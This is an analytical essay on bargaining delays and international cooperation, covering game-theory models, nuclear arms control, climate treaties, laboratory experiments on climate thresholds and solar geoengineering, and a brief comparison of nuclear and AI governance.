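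Fearon suggested that domestic politics might delay agreement. A government may need several ministries and interest groups to approve each new offer, which makes changing its position difficult. The subject may also be hard to divide. In the cloning talks, for example, a government that thought research cloning destroyed human lives could not easily compromise with one that thought it might save lives.

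Even when unlimited compromises are available, delay can return if the bargainers are unsure about each other. Bargainers who badly need a deal want to look as if they don't, so those who can easily wait must hold out long enough to prove it. The less bargainers lose by waiting, the longer this takes. Fearon accepted that theory does not settle whether smaller losses from waiting lengthen delay. Under some restrictive conditions, such as when one side makes all the offers and only the other has a secret, the delay shrinks to nothing as those losses fall. Other models have equilibria in which it grows without limit. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul found that if each side is unsure about the other's bargaining strategy, a war of attrition emerges under almost any rules for making offers.

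### Hidden and changing costs

The basic model has an odd implication: the state that suffers more from a stalemate can be more likely to win. Suppose State 1's cost rises to 5 while State 2's stays at 0.1, a fiftyfold difference. State 1 now needs a better chance of winning to make waiting worthwhile, so in equilibrium State 2 has to concede faster. State 1 then wins about 95 per cent of the time. The formula may still describe the delay, but the model is a poor account of bargaining power.

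Fearon's second version, in which each state knows only its own cost, gives a more sensible answer. Each state values its preferred deal at 1 and the other at 0, and its cost is equally likely to be any value between 1 and 2. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a state with a cost of 2 concedes immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 waits about 8 years, and one with a cost of 1.1 waits about 34. The state with the lower cost always gets its preferred deal. Both would save time if they could compare costs at the start, but neither would have a reason to report its cost truthfully.

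More patient states also take longer to agree in this version. The expected delay is about 0.31/r, where r is the discount rate, or 6 years at a rate of 5 per cent and 31 years at 1 per cent. Fearon put it at roughly 1/r, but that is the average time of the later of the two planned concessions, and the dispute ends with the earlier one. If both states are known to have costs of 1.5, the original formula gives a similar delay of 6.7 years at 5 per cent. In this example, then, keeping costs secret affects who wins much more than how long the dispute lasts.

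The model also keeps each state's costs constant. In *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information* (2021), Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon let payoffs during the contest vary at random and gave the players different payoffs for quitting. This eliminated the equilibria in which players randomise over when to give in, however small the variation or the difference between the players. Fearon's delay comes from this kind of randomising, so the result is a serious problem for the full-information version of the model.

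Fluctuating costs undermine Fearon's constant rate of concession more than the general idea that rivals may waste time waiting for each other. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2022) models two firms deciding when to leave a market with room for only one. The paper finds an equilibrium with costly waiting even though the firms would receive different amounts for closing down. In that equilibrium, the firms may quit with some probability when market conditions reach particular levels, rather than giving up at a steady rate.

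Actors may also wait because they expect conditions to change. In Simsek and Yildiz's *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, each side knows how strong it is now but may be too optimistic about how a coming event, such as an election, will affect its position. If both expect to be stronger afterwards, which cannot be true of both, they may put off a deal that would benefit them today. This can happen even when neither side has a secret and nothing limits the compromises they can make.

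### Why rivals keep useful information to themselves

In Fearon's model, states know what each deal would bring them, but parties to a dispute about the future often do not, and may need each other's knowledge to find out. *Modeling the forms of international cooperation* (Morrow, 1994) examines how this need interacts with a conflict over terms. Two actors must choose between the same two options and want their choices to match, but they do not know whether they prefer the same one. Each has some private information about this, and they can exchange messages that are not binding and have no direct effect on their payoffs.

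Actors whose interests are likely to coincide can share what they know and choose the better option together, but if their interests are likely to conflict, each has a reason to say whatever will get the option it prefers. Suppose State B gets a payoff of 1 from State A's rules and 2 from its own, and its scientists are checking whether A's rules could cause an accident. If A would switch rules after hearing of a danger, B gains by reporting one whatever its scientists find. A knows this, so it ignores the report even when the danger is real. The two states may therefore be unable to share what they know about the accident even if both want to prevent it.

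Letting one actor lead settles the dispute over terms, because the other follows to avoid a mismatch that would hurt it too. But the follower will then withhold information that the leader could use to choose an option that suits only the leader. Morrow concluded that an arrangement can solve either the conflict over terms or the lack of shared information, but not both. Research alone may therefore not settle a dispute that looks technical. Even if A's rules were safe, B might not believe a reassuring estimate from A's own scientists.

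A neutral mediator may help. In *A Battle-of-the-Sexes Game with Incomplete Information*, Banks and Calvert studied players who want to match their choices but who also do better, on average, when the one with more at stake gets its way. They found that communication and mediation could achieve the best available balance between these aims, and that in some conditions only mediation could. But states may not use a mediator when they most need one. In the model in *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation*, states hand decisions to an international organisation only if their preferences are already fairly close and they are not very uncertain about those preferences. Even then, they waste effort misrepresenting what they want.

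### Which results hold up

The best direct evidence comes from *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), in which Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff studied a random sample of international agreements on different issues. Agreements without an end date had taken twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date or a short expected life. This fits Fearon's prediction, but negotiators choose whether to include an end date, and they may leave it out of treaties that would have been difficult anyway. The sample also excludes talks that never produced an agreement.

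Fearon's comparisons also support this, though he did not offer them as a full test. States expect border settlements to last, and border disputes can continue for decades. Russia and Japan, for example, have given up trade and investment while disputing the Kuril Islands. By contrast, central banks often agree quickly to steady a currency, which is a short-term task. But land and exchange rates differ in many other ways, and Fearon acknowledged that how much leaders discount the future is hard to measure.

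When several states are building a lasting institution, one that holds out risks being left behind, which may partly offset the incentive to hold out that permanence creates. During the talks on the Single European Act, which set up the European Community's single market, France and Germany raised the possibility of forming their own free trade area whenever negotiations with Britain stalled. Fearon points out that this risk works like a higher discount rate, because a state may lose the future benefits it is waiting for. The risk puts little pressure on a state whose consent is essential, such as one of only two rivals able to build a dangerous technology.

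The exact delays, and the odd prediction that the state suffering more will usually win, should not be applied to real disputes. The effects of danger and distance are more reliable because they depend mainly on how the harm from waiting compares with the value of winning. Both effects still require an obstacle to compromise, whether domestic politics, secrecy or the subject of the dispute. The claim about permanence also requires such an obstacle and has some statistical support, so an end date or a right to renegotiate may be worth having even when both sides would prefer a lasting agreement. If each side would rather have no deal than the outcome the other wants, a shorter agreement could make a deal possible as well as speed up the talks, because a state that would never accept its rival's rules permanently might accept them for five years.

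## How far did shared fear carry nuclear and climate governance?

Shared fear of nuclear war and severe climate change has not been enough to make rival governments resolve either threat. They have signed important treaties on both, but they have also spent decades arguing over who should give up what, and in what order.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That June, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority run or inspect every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mining. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was working. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.

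Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons first, destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and work out controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

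The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but each side's proposal would have left the other vulnerable during the transition. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Their behaviour suggests that each government preferred an arms race to the other's plan. If so, they were in the rival-futures game, mainly because of power.

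*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about artificial intelligence. Among them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame growing Cold War tension, secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics for its failure. They add that between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb led governments to seriously consider proposals that would normally have looked naive. Fear therefore made the powers willing to discuss more options, but it did not lead them to agree.

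### Waiting for the other side to give way

Inspection remained an obstacle to agreement in the 1950s. American officials argued that they could not safely sign a deal they could not verify, and Soviet leaders expected inspectors to spy. Nikita Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that inspectors would be like a mouse in a room with cheese, which will always go for the cheese.

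Fearon accepts that monitoring was a real obstacle but thinks the terms mattered more. He cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who found that most American officials preferred the risk of an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal would have let each country photograph the other from the air. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, supported it mainly to relieve public pressure for arms control while the United States was ahead. In a memo that June, Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this advantage "should not be cheaply relinquished".

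Fearon takes the memo as evidence of a war of attrition: Dulles thought the arms race was worth its cost because the other side would give way first. The memo is good evidence of how one powerful official reasoned, but Evangelista thinks the American military chiefs did not regard the race as costly and could block concessions. Dulles's confidence also fits Fearon's model poorly, because the states in it expect to gain nothing by waiting. He was more like the bargainers Simsek and Yildiz describe, who put off a deal because they expect to be stronger later. If so, he misjudged the timing, because the Soviet Union kept up the race for another three decades.

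The agreements that followed covered activities that each side could monitor from a distance. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, they banned all tests except those underground. Either could detect a test in the atmosphere and respond by resuming its own. Satellites later made it possible to count missile launchers without entering the other country, and in 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile defences and new missile deployments. By then, Fearon notes, they were arguing mostly about which missiles to count and at what levels to set the limits. American military leaders often cited verification when their real objection was to the terms.

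Measures against accidental war needed much less bargaining. Eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Both gained a way to explain a false alarm without having to give up any weapons.

Limits on arsenals did less than their prominence suggests. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, whom Fearon discusses, argue that American and Soviet agreements did not greatly change what either side built. The 1972 limits covered launchers but let each side put more warheads on its missiles, and the world's stockpile kept rising until it peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. People had feared nuclear war throughout, but deep cuts came only as the Cold War ended, when the superpowers' larger dispute over the future of Europe and the world had eased.

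### The bargain over who may have the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, required few immediate concessions from the superpowers. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted international inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep theirs, but had to pursue negotiations towards disarmament. All parties could share in the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

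According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. Many other states also gained, because a country that gave up the bomb could expect its neighbours to do the same. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so four of today's nine nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty.

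The disarmament half of the bargain is harder to enforce than the non-proliferation half. Inspectors can check whether a country is diverting uranium, but the nuclear powers accepted no deadline for disarmament and no inspections to confirm it. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, partly because some states without the bomb would not accept a permanent commitment. The limited term helped make a deal possible, much as Fearon's theory would suggest. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons could no longer let it lapse if the nuclear powers did not disarm.

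### Deterrence or abolition

States that fear nuclear war still disagree about whether a safe world would contain nuclear weapons. Governments that rely on deterrence want to keep enough weapons to make any attack on them suicidal. They argue that fear of retaliation has kept the great powers from fighting one another. They also argue that in a disarmed world, the first country to rebuild its weapons in secret could threaten everyone else. Supporters of abolition reply that if states keep the weapons ready for use, someone will eventually use them, perhaps by mistake.

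Part of this dispute is about facts, and history cannot settle it. A 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year would add up to a 63 per cent chance over a century, but would still leave about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for eight decades. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 could therefore reflect effective deterrence, a good deal of luck, or both. Other parts of the dispute are about values and power. Some people think it is wrong to threaten millions of civilians even if the threat works, and some states resent a permanent division between those who may have the bomb and those who may not.

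The abolitionists wrote their preferred end state into the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017. It bans making, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use the weapons, and has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states did not attend.

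Official statements can make the disagreement look smaller than it is, because a government gives up little by endorsing a distant end state if other countries have to act first. In November 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, said that states should eventually ban and destroy all nuclear weapons. But China is enlarging its own arsenal and has not joined the treaty to ban and eliminate such weapons.

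### Nuclear agreements in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Russia had offered to keep to the main limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes each government's position. American officials wanted a new treaty to include Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing stockpile. China refused to take part at this stage, saying the two larger powers should cut first. Russia said it would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

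In May 2026, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed to agree on the outcome of a review conference for the third time in a row. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) also reports that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The five accuse one another of starting an arms race, but they share an interest in avoiding disarmament demands from the other parties.

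The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and repeated the 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Earlier that day, President Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, it asks the United States to give up 2,000 weapons.

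Agreements to prevent accidents have lasted better. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still carry out several risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, although no treaty now limits their arsenals. The two countries notify each other of certain missile launches in advance, as do Russia and China. China and the United States have no such agreement, although China voluntarily gave notice of missile tests in 2024 and 2026. The article describes a three-way agreement as one of the more feasible next steps, because advance notice helps states avoid misreading a launch and China's voluntary notices suggest it sees value in them.

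### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

In the same Shenzhen statement, the three presidents announced joint plans to produce more petroleum products. Burning fossil fuels is the main cause of climate change, but it also provides most of the world's energy, so a government that fears climate change can still want fossil fuels.

Ozone depletion was an easier problem. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator and spray-can chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. They later agreed to phase them out entirely. Only a few industries made the chemicals, and substitutes were becoming available. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members set up a fund to help poorer ones comply. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

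In *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, DeCanio and Fremstad (2013) suggest that the major powers may have faced no conflict of interest over ozone, because the damage was serious enough for each to want to cut its ozone-depleting emissions regardless of what the others did. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used official estimates of the costs and benefits for the United States. Those estimates put the cost of the controls to Americans at about $21 billion and the benefits at more than $1 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer, even if no other country acted.

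The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, but set no targets for developing countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. Sunstein used estimates that the protocol would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. These figures depend heavily on how economists value distant and catastrophic harm, but a government that believed them had little reason to join. The chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol are also strong greenhouse gases, and DeCanio and Fremstad report that phasing them out reduced emissions by about five times as much as Kyoto required.

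In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments stopped trying to agree on each country's share of the effort. They adopted a common goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to keep it to 1.5°C. Each government writes its own pledge, revises it every five years, and faces no penalty for missing it. This let nearly every state join, because none had to accept another's view of a fair share. But the pledges don't have to add up to the goal. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the world is on course for 2.8°C of warming this century, according to Vasilopoulos in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*.

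### Can severe danger change the game?

DeCanio and Fremstad think a clearer view of the danger could make a stronger climate agreement possible. They begin with the 144 games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). They keep the 25 in which both players prefer joint cuts to joint pollution and each suffers from the other's pollution. These include the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same payoffs as the arsenal game described earlier, and Assurance, which they call the Coordination Game.

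| | B cuts | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A pollutes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in that each country's two best results have swapped places, so each does best if both cut emissions. Each country knows that it would suffer from any catastrophe its own pollution caused, so it no longer wants to pollute while the other cuts. Both cutting is then an equilibrium, but so is both polluting. DeCanio and Fremstad argue that the world is in this game if governments take the threat to civilisation seriously, and that their failure to do so may be the main obstacle to a treaty.

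Even in this game, a cautious government that fears climate change may pollute because it distrusts its rival. Polluting guarantees it a payoff of at least 2, while cutting could leave it with 1 if its rival does not cut too. A treaty could still help, since neither country would want to break it once both had begun to cut.

The argument also depends on how much each country's own actions change the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a country 1,000 units and its share of emissions cuts would cost 5. If those cuts lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, they would be worth 10 and the country would make them. If they lowered it by only a tenth of a point, they would be worth 1, and the country would rather free ride, benefiting from other countries' cuts without making its own. A very large emitter may reduce the risk enough to justify its own cuts, but most countries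 would not, however severe the catastrophe. A known threshold could solve this problem, because each country's contribution might then decide whether the world crossed it.

### An experiment with a hidden threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether people would act together to stay clear of such a threshold. Students played for real money in groups of ten. Each began with €31 and could buy up to ten chips for a common pool at 10 cents each, then ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players could propose a group target and pledge individual amounts, but nobody had to keep a pledge.

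If everyone bought 15 chips, each player would spend €6, receive €7.50 from the pool and finish with €32.50. If nobody bought any, each would finish with €16. Once a group was heading for exactly 150 chips, a player who held back a €1 chip would save 95 cents (the price less the 5-cent return) but lose €15. Nobody therefore had a reason to cheat, and the players only had to coordinate.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Within that range, holding back an expensive chip still saved 95 cents, but it raised the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which cost that player 15 cents on average. The group lost €2 in expected value for every €1 a player saved. All ten players would have been better off if everyone had bought all their chips, but each did better individually by holding back the expensive ones,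 as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The groups behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When players knew the threshold, they usually bought enough chips to avoid the catastrophe. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in some versions could be anything from €10 to €20, made little difference. When players did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed and catastrophe was almost certain. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that this explains why countries agree on a collective goal for avoiding disaster and then act as if unaware of the risk.

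With the payoffs above, cooperation remains an equilibrium if the threshold's possible range is less than about 16 chips wide, because the added risk from holding back a chip then costs a player more than 95 cents. A range from 145 to 155 is therefore narrow enough, while one from 140 to 160 is too wide. In their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour did change sharply around such a dividing line. People also cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing none, according to a summary of later experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

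The real climate resembles the uncertain version of the experiment. Governments chose the 1.5°C and 2°C limits as targets, and scientists do not know of a catastrophe that begins exactly at either. But the experiment tested shared fear under favorable conditions, because the students all faced the same costs and the same loss, and none of them earned a living by selling what the group was trying to reduce.

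### States that expect to gain

DeCanio and Fremstad leave out countries that would benefit from continued pollution. They accept that a small state rich in oil or gas might want the rest of the world to keep burning it, but say this does not apply to the major powers. They also set aside claims that some regions would gain from warming, which they consider poorly supported.

Both exclusions make agreement look easier than it is. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia are the world's three largest oil producers, and two of them are major powers. Governments also act on what they believe, whether or not the evidence supports it. Vladimir Putin told a climate conference in Moscow in 2003 that Russians might spend less on fur coats in a warmer world. A government that expects milder winters and profits from fuel may still fear the worst warming, but it will prefer a different temperature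 and pace of change than an island state losing its land.

These differences stopped governments from agreeing on an overall statement at the United Nations climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia opposed any explicit reference to phasing out fossil fuels, while the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. The Saudi negotiator argued that the Arab states had produced less than 2 per cent of past emissions and that rich industrial countries should bear most of the burden. The United States did not attend. Vasilopoulos reports that no climate conference had failed in this way since Copenhagen in 2009.

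Observers disagree about who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weaknesses on finance, and blame the European Union for threatening to walk out. On either account, each camp preferred having no statement to having the one the other side would accept, as the British and American governments had over cloning.

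COP31's failure to produce a climate deal did less damage than the collapse of a binding treaty would have. The Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that governments still adopted decisions on several separate subjects. Their national pledges under the Paris Agreement do not depend on a conference statement, and the agreement can survive considerable conflict because it requires little of any one state.

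### Separating fear from verification, cost and power

Fear was present in both the successes and the failures, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Comparing similar agreements gives a rough idea of what else mattered.

| Agreement that succeeded | Attempt that failed or fell short | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Ban on all nuclear tests, 1963 | Verification |
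| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Power |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Cost |

The test bans are the closest comparison because the same governments discussed a partial and a full ban in the same year, soon after the Cuban missile crisis. Each would have accepted some version of a full ban, but they could not agree on how to inspect underground sites. The other two comparisons are weaker. The Baruch Plan would have required far more of states than the NPT did, and it came more than twenty years earlier. Ozone loss and climate change differ in their science and in how soon people expected to be harmed.

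Shared fear largely explains why Washington and Moscow set up a direct line and agreed to notify each other of missile launches, steps that cost little and did not change the balance of power. It also led governments to negotiate over arsenals and emissions and helps explain why they adopted common goals, but how much they then gave up depended on other things. In arms control, each side accepted limits it could verify and that did not leave it weaker than its rival. Verification was less of an obstacle in climate negotiations, since governments can estimate a country's carbon emissions fairly well from the fuel it burns. The larger obstacles were the cost of replacing that fuel and the income producers would lose.

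### Are nuclear institutions a model for AI?

Some proposals for governing advanced AI borrow from nuclear history. One would create an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another, "Chips for Peace", is named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Participating states would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits widely and restrict the supply of advanced chips to states that stayed out. Chips would take the place of enriched uranium as a scarce physical input that governments can track.

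Critics think AI is too different from nuclear weapons to be governed the same way. AI is useful throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons have a narrow military use. Software would be harder for inspectors to detect than a reactor, and private companies do much of the AI research. AI is also developing fast and unpredictably, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

Hatz answers that researchers can learn from the comparison without copying the institutions. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing strategic rivalry and warnings about approaches that are likely to fail, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For Hatz, finding that a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI is also a useful lesson. This is a good reason to study the history, but it does not support any particular institution. Hatz's review probably also makes the comparison look more fruitful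 than a wider sample would, because it includes only works that set out to draw insights for AI from the nuclear case and excludes discussions of the analogy that do not examine that case in enough detail.

The most important difference is what states have to give up. A country that renounces nuclear weapons can keep its power stations, and the NPT promises help with them. An AI system that could help design a weapon may also write software and develop medicines, so limiting its capabilities could also limit the benefits. AI resembles fossil fuels in this respect, and a treaty to restrain it could face both the costs that weakened Kyoto and the problems of verification and power that held back arms control.

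The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Rivals may therefore find it easier to exchange warnings about AI accidents than to share methods for preventing them.

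Boudreaux and colleagues draw a less hopeful lesson from the contrast between the Baruch Plan and the NPT. They argue that rivals will see a leading country's offer to share control as an attempt to preserve its lead, and they expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers see restraint as in their common interest. Nuclear rivals reached that point after each could destroy the other. Waiting for a similar balance in AI could be dangerous, because in a model by Stafford and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, a technology race is especially risky when the competitors are closely matched.

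## What happens when one actor can impose the outcome it prefers?

In the disputes over cloning, arms and emissions, a government that disliked a proposed deal could refuse to join it. Refusing would offer little protection against solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. A country that did this would change the temperature for every other country. The leading proposal is for aircraft to spray tiny particles into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above most weather. Volcanoes sometimes put similar particles there, and after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, average surface temperatures fell by about 0.5°C for a year or two.

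The particles would not remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic. They might also damage the ozone layer and shift rainfall, helping farmers in one region and hurting those in another. Governments could therefore agree that severe warming is dangerous but still disagree about whether to use this technology and what temperature to aim for.

### Free riders and free drivers

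When cooling the planet is cheap enough for one country to do alone, the country that wants the most cooling can provide it, and the world may cool too much. The economist Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, called such a country a free driver. He put the cost of offsetting this century's projected warming with particles that reflect sunlight at roughly $8 billion a year, which even a medium-sized economy could afford. Emissions cuts have the opposite problem, because countries free ride on one another's cuts and the world cuts too little.

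Martin Weitzman coined the word "gob" for something that can be good or bad, depending on who receives it and how much they get. Cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the atmosphere is an example. A country whose crops are failing in the heat may want a lot of cooling, while a cold country may want none. If each country chooses how much to spray and nobody can remove the particles, the total will be whatever the country that wants the most cooling prefers. Other countries cannot lower the total by spraying less, because that country will make up the difference.

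In the rival-futures game, a state that disliked its rival's rules could fall back on having no common rules. Countries facing a free driver don't have that option, because if talks fail, they get the free driver's preferred temperature.

### Testing free driving in the laboratory

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested this prediction with students at the University of Bologna. Pairs of students formed teams, and six teams played together for 15 rounds. In each round, a team chose how many units of geoengineering to produce, up to 15, and earned

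150 − 4|g| − 10|G − G*|

points, where g is the team's own production, G is the total for all six teams, and G* is the total that the team would like best. The vertical bars mean that only the size of a number counts, so a team loses 10 points for each unit by which the total is too high or too low for it. Two teams wanted a total of 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. The instructions never mentioned the climate.

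The table shows what each team would earn at three different totals if the two keenest teams shared all the work equally.

| Total (G) | Each team wanting 2 | Each team wanting 6 | Each team wanting 10 | All six teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 90 | 50 | 540 |
| 6 | 110 | 150 | 98 | 716 |
| 10 | 70 | 110 | 130 | 620 |

The group earns most when the total is 6. But two teams want a total of 10, and each unit from 6 to 10 gives both of them 10 points. A team spends only 4 points to produce a unit, so these two have a reason to continue until the total reaches 10. Each of those units also takes 10 points from each of the other four teams. The group therefore loses 24 points per unit, or 96 altogether, and earns about 87 per cent of the maximum.

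The students behaved almost exactly as predicted. The total averaged 9.8, and the keenest teams did 86 per cent of the work. Groups earned 82 per cent of the best possible amount, slightly less than predicted, because the total varied from round to round.

Free driving still earned the group as a whole more than the 540 points it would have earned by doing nothing. A complete ban would have helped the teams that wanted 2 and hurt the other four. This result depends on invented payoffs that leave out side effects, but it shows that stopping a free driver does not necessarily lead to the best outcome.

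### What happened when teams could push back

In another version of the game, teams could also produce negative units, which cancelled other teams' work. A real country might do this by releasing a gas that warms the planet, or a chemical that neutralises the particles.

In theory, this should produce the best total but waste most of the effort. Whenever the total is between 2 and 10, the keenest teams gain by pushing it up and the least keen gain by pushing it down, so both go to their limits. Two teams produce 15 units each, two produce −15 each, and the two in the middle add 3 each to bring the total to 6. The teams use 66 units of effort to reach a total that needed only 6, and the group's earnings fall to 476 points, about two-thirds of the best possible amount.

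The students earned only 34 per cent of the best possible amount, half of the 67 per cent that Abatayo and colleagues had predicted and less than half of what they would have earned by doing nothing. The teams pushed against each other less than expected, and doing so cost them only 22 per cent of the best possible earnings. They lost another 44 per cent because the total repeatedly ended up far from 6.

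The average total was 5.97, but the total was exactly 6 in only 4.4 per cent of rounds. It was 0 or less in about 23 per cent of rounds and 15 or more in about 16 per cent. Such swings reduce earnings even if they average out. If the total alternated between 0 and 12, it would average 6, but the teams' distances from their ideals would add up to 36 in every round, compared with 16 when the total is steady at 6. The group would earn 200 fewer points a round, a loss equal to 28 per cent of the best possible earnings.

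The teams probably caused the swings by trying to avoid a fight. Many stopped short of their limits, but the others could not tell by how much, so every team had to guess what five others would do. In the basic game, the teams that wanted less had no reason to produce anything, and only the two that wanted the most had to coordinate. Teams also lost much less by missing the best total when just two played each other, at 8 per cent.

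The swings became smaller as the students gained experience over 15 rounds, but they never disappeared. Real governments would not get that much practice, but they could talk to one another and watch each other's aircraft, while the teams had no way to communicate.

### A replication with milder free driving

*Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar game with 192 students at the University of Wyoming. The students played as individuals in groups of three, with new partners each round. The average total was 10.01, again almost exactly what the keenest player wanted.

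The keenest players produced only 64 per cent of the total, though, compared with 86 per cent in Bologna, because the other players contributed even when it was against their own interests. This milder free driving changed who produced the cooling but hardly changed the amount. Giving the players unequal budgets did lower the average total, but only to 9.15.

When players could cancel each other's work, the average total was again close to 6, and groups earned between 25 and 50 per cent of the best possible amount. Two laboratories have now found the same pattern with different groups and rules. But both used the same losses and ideal totals of 2, 6 and 10, so the conflict was built into the game. The experiments are good evidence that people follow a free driver's incentives when they have them, but they don't show which countries, if any, have those incentives.

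### Voting on the temperature

Weitzman thought free driving might be easier to govern than free riding, because countries would only have to choose a level, not agree on how to divide a large bill. He proposed that they choose it by voting.

Suppose each unit of cooling above a person's ideal does harm λ, and each unit below it does harm 1 − λ. A small increase in cooling hurts the share of people, F, who already have as much as they want, and helps everyone else. The best level is where the harm and the benefit balance, so λF = (1 − λ)(1 − F), which simplifies to F = 1 − λ. Countries can find this level by requiring a share λ of the votes to raise cooling and a share 1 − λ to lower it.

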